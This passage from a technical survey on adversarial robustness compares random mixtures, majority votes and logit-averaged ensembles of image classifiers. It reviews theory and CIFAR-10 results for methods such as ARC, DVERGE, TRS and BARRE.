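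In the earlier greyscale example, raising one pixel fools model A and lowering it fools model B, so either model alone has an error of 1. If the system picks each model with probability one half, the attacker can fool only one of them at a time, and the error falls to 1/2. If B's weakness lies in a different pixel, one perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can change both pixels and fool both models, so the error is 1, the same as for either model alone.

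Mixing also has a cost. On an image where only A can be fooled, B alone has an error of 0 and the mixture has an error of 1/2. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the models' error rates under attack, and $s$ the share of images on which the attacker can fool both models but never with the same perturbation. The mixture's error over all images is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_A + e_B - s).$$

An even split between the two models has a lower error than the better model alone only if $s$ is larger than the difference between $e_A$ and $e_B$. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this and show that no uneven split has a lower error than both the even split and the better model alone.

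An error of 1/2 is an average over many random picks. An attacker who can submit the same altered image five times has a 97% chance of fooling the system at least once. Picking a model at random can make failure less likely, but the system can still fail on an image if any of its models does.

### Votes and averages

A majority vote can make such an image safe. The table gives the worst-case error for three equally weighted models.

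| Most models that one perturbation can fool | Random pick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 1, if both give the same wrong answer |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

A majority vote removes weaknesses that belong to a minority of the models and makes the majority's weaknesses worse. A random classifier can also be converted into a vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this by drawing the random choices in advance and taking a majority vote over them, which gives a fixed classifier. With enough draws, its loss under attack is closely related to that of the original.

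Many ensembles average their members' logits instead. If every member gives the correct class the highest logit, the average does too. But one member that is wrong by a large margin can outweigh the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct an example with two linear classifiers and two equally common points. Each classifier is right about a different point, with a score of 1, and wrong about the other, with a score of −3. The average score is −1 at both points, so the averaged classifier is always wrong, while each member is wrong only half the time.

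An ensemble that averages logits can even predict a class that none of its members predicts. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 4 and 0 in one model and 0, 4 and 5 in another. The first model predicts cat and the second predicts truck, but the averaged logits are 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so the ensemble predicts dog.

Averaging the outputs of two models can also give the right answer when both models are wrong. If one model scores "dog" slightly above "cat" for an image of a cat, and the other scores "truck" slightly above "cat", the average may still rank "cat" highest. An input that defeats every member is therefore certain to defeat an averaged ensemble only if all the members score the same wrong class above the right one.

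### What the theory guarantees

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture has a lower (better) worst-case score. The mixture chooses, with suitable probabilities, between the original classifier and a second one that performs best against the strongest attack on the first.

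The proof assumes two classes and an attacker who does not randomise. It also assumes a penalty on the attacker, either for each image altered or for the size of the change, whereas the standard setting has no penalty for perturbations within the budget. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the analysis to attackers who also randomise.

Pinot and colleagues also conclude that, under the same assumptions, an attacker who must choose an attack before seeing the classifier always does worse than one who can tailor the attack to it. An attack that works on every classifier is therefore never the best attack on any of them.

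Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, drop the penalty and give an exact condition for any number of classes. For each image, they take the total probability of the models that the attacker can fool separately and subtract the largest total that one perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. The mixture's error is the average error of its members minus the average gap:

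$$R_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i \alpha_i R_i - \mathbb{E}[\text{gap}].$$

A mixture beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error. Adding a weak model raises the average error, so its weaknesses must conflict with those of the others on enough images to offset the increase.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomness is not essential with two classes, because for every random mixture, some deterministic weighted ensemble does better. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) conclude that randomness can matter a great deal for discrete data with more than two classes. None of these results shows how large the gap between random and deterministic ensembles is for real networks.

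### Ensembles trained to fail differently

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used several fixed models to build adversarial inputs for training another ImageNet model, which then made predictions on its own. The method addressed a flaw in single-step adversarial training, which taught models to weaken the attack instead of resisting it. At a budget of 16/256, one model trained with the single-step method misclassified 26.6% of the inputs that a single-step attack built using that model, but 36.3% of those built using an ordinary network.

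Their method made models more robust to transferred attacks, and one of the models won the first round of a 2017 defence competition. They designed it to resist attackers who cannot see the model's parameters, so the result is little evidence about white-box attacks on several models at once.

Pinot and colleagues tried to make two models fail differently. They trained the first adversarially and the second on adversarial inputs built for the first, then chose between them at random, using the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this mixture had 55% accuracy against a version of PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

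This gain appeared only because the attack was weak. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that adapted PGD follows the gradient of the average loss. When two models in the ensemble are vulnerable in different directions, that gradient can point between them and produce a perturbation that fools neither model, even though the attacker could easily fool either one.

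Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes each model in turn, estimates the shortest route to a wrong answer, and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation. It keeps the step only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists, but not that it fools as many members as possible.

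The ARC attack reduced the accuracy of mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method to below that of a single adversarially trained model on all five network designs tested. The second model in the mixture had no robustness of its own, and the mixture did best when it never picked that model.

Later methods train the models in an ensemble together. DVERGE, from 2020, encourages them to rely on different non-robust features. TRS, from 2021, makes each model's output change more smoothly and pushes the models' gradients apart. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20 networks trained with each method on CIFAR-10. Each DVERGE model correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial inputs built against the other two, so few attacks transferred between models, but attacks aimed directly at a model defeated it completely.

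When the system picked one of the three DVERGE models at random, its accuracy at 8/255 was 43.36% under adapted PGD and 14.88% under ARC. ARC was also much stronger than PGD against the TRS models, none of which was robust on its own. These tests used random picks, so they do not measure how well an ensemble that averages the DVERGE or TRS models would do.

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE, a defence that combines adversarially trained networks. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble. As a baseline, they trained networks independently from different random starting points. The table compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 when a network is picked at random and perturbations are limited to 8/255.

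| Mixture | Adapted PGD | ARC | One adversarially trained model, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues' method, two ResNet-20s | 61.10% | 40.71% | 42.36% |
| DVERGE, three ResNet-20s | 43.36% | 14.88% | 42.36% |
| Independent training, four ResNet-18s | 54.49% | 51.43% | 48.72% |
| BARRE, four ResNet-18s | 54.07% | 52.13% | 48.72% |

Independent training gained 2.7 points over the single ResNet-18, and training the members to differ added only another 0.7. These gains may also shrink under a better attack. The last two rows use a version of ARC that goes through the models in random order, and this change alone lowered the mixtures' measured accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

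The gains are small compared with what is theoretically possible. The mixture's measured error was 48.6%. If no perturbation fooled more than one of the four independently trained networks, the error could fall to about 13%, or to 19% after accounting for their mistakes on unaltered images.

ROBIN, the ensemble of ten yes-or-no classifiers described earlier, gained about as little. With ResNet-18 networks, its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 44.4%, compared with 43.2% for one ordinary ten-class model. Qian and colleagues found that the members' gradients were poorly aligned and concluded that the members do not share perturbations. But poorly aligned gradients also made PGD fail against the DVERGE models, so this conclusion needs to be tested with a joint attack.

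### Ensembles compared with the best single models

An averaged ensemble did no better than BARRE. MRBoost, which trains such ensembles, reached 52.15% with four ResNet-18s, which together take four times as much computation to run as one. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that adversarially training a single larger network gives about the same robustness for the same computation.

The best single models, the WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues and the vision transformer by Wu and colleagues, have robust accuracies of about 74% and 75%, more than 20 points higher than these ensembles. Progress has therefore come mainly from improving single models. The gap does not show that ensembles are a bad idea, however, because the single models used better networks and much more data.

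Combining those two models might still help. Their error rates differ by 1.26 points, so picking one at random with equal probability would beat the transformer only if, for more than 1.26% of the images, each model could be fooled but no single perturbation fooled both. If that share were 3%, the mixture's accuracy would be 75.8%, less than one point above the transformer's.

### How many always-failed images have a common adversarial input

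The DVERGE result shows that models can share adversarial inputs even when transfer between pairs of them is low. If at least one of the three models classifies a perturbed image correctly, a model picked at random is right at least a third of the time. The average accuracy was 14.88%, so this can be true of at most 44.6% of the images. For at least 55% of the images, ARC therefore found a perturbation that fooled all three models, although each model misclassified only about 13% of the adversarial inputs built on another model. A transfer test can miss the perturbations that a joint attack finds, because it tries only the one built on the surrogate and doesn't search for one that fools every model.

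The DVERGE models were not robust, but results for robust models support the same conclusion. For BARRE mixtures of two models, the formula for $s$ gives 5.6% to 5.9% across three network designs. This is the share of test images on which the attacks could fool each model separately but found no single perturbation that fooled both. Each model fails on about half of the test set or more, so these images make up about a tenth of either model's failures.

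A similar calculation works for the four independently trained ResNet-18s. Their average error is 51.4% and the mixture's is 48.6%, so the average matching penny gap is 2.8 points. If all four models fail on an image but no single perturbation fools them all, each perturbation fools at most three, and the gap on that image is at least 25 points. Such images can therefore make up at most 11.2% of the test set. If all four models failed on 40% of images, the highest share that Wang and colleagues reported for their own four, then on at least 72% of those images a single perturbation would fool all four.

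These estimates are rough because both the separate and the joint attacks can miss perturbations. The estimates also include clean errors, which inflate the share of images with a common adversarial input. The networks in each mixture had the same design and training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested robust ImageNet classifiers at 4/255 that differed much more from one another. Transfer between those classifiers was low, but nobody appears to have attacked them jointly.

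A joint attack on the 17 models that Schwinn and colleagues studied would show whether combining them removes their shared failures on the 2,471 images, the largest known set on which every model tested fails. Researchers would first remove the images that any of the models misclassifies without a perturbation. For each remaining image, they would search for a single perturbation within 8/255 that fools as many models as possible. The search should use ARC and the min-max method described earlier, starting from the perturbations found for each of the 17 models separately and from random points.

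For each image, the researchers would record the largest number of the 17 models that a single perturbation fooled, and the wrong answers those models gave. If repeated searches never found a perturbation that fooled more than eight models, a majority vote would probably classify the image correctly, even though every model fails on it when attacked alone.
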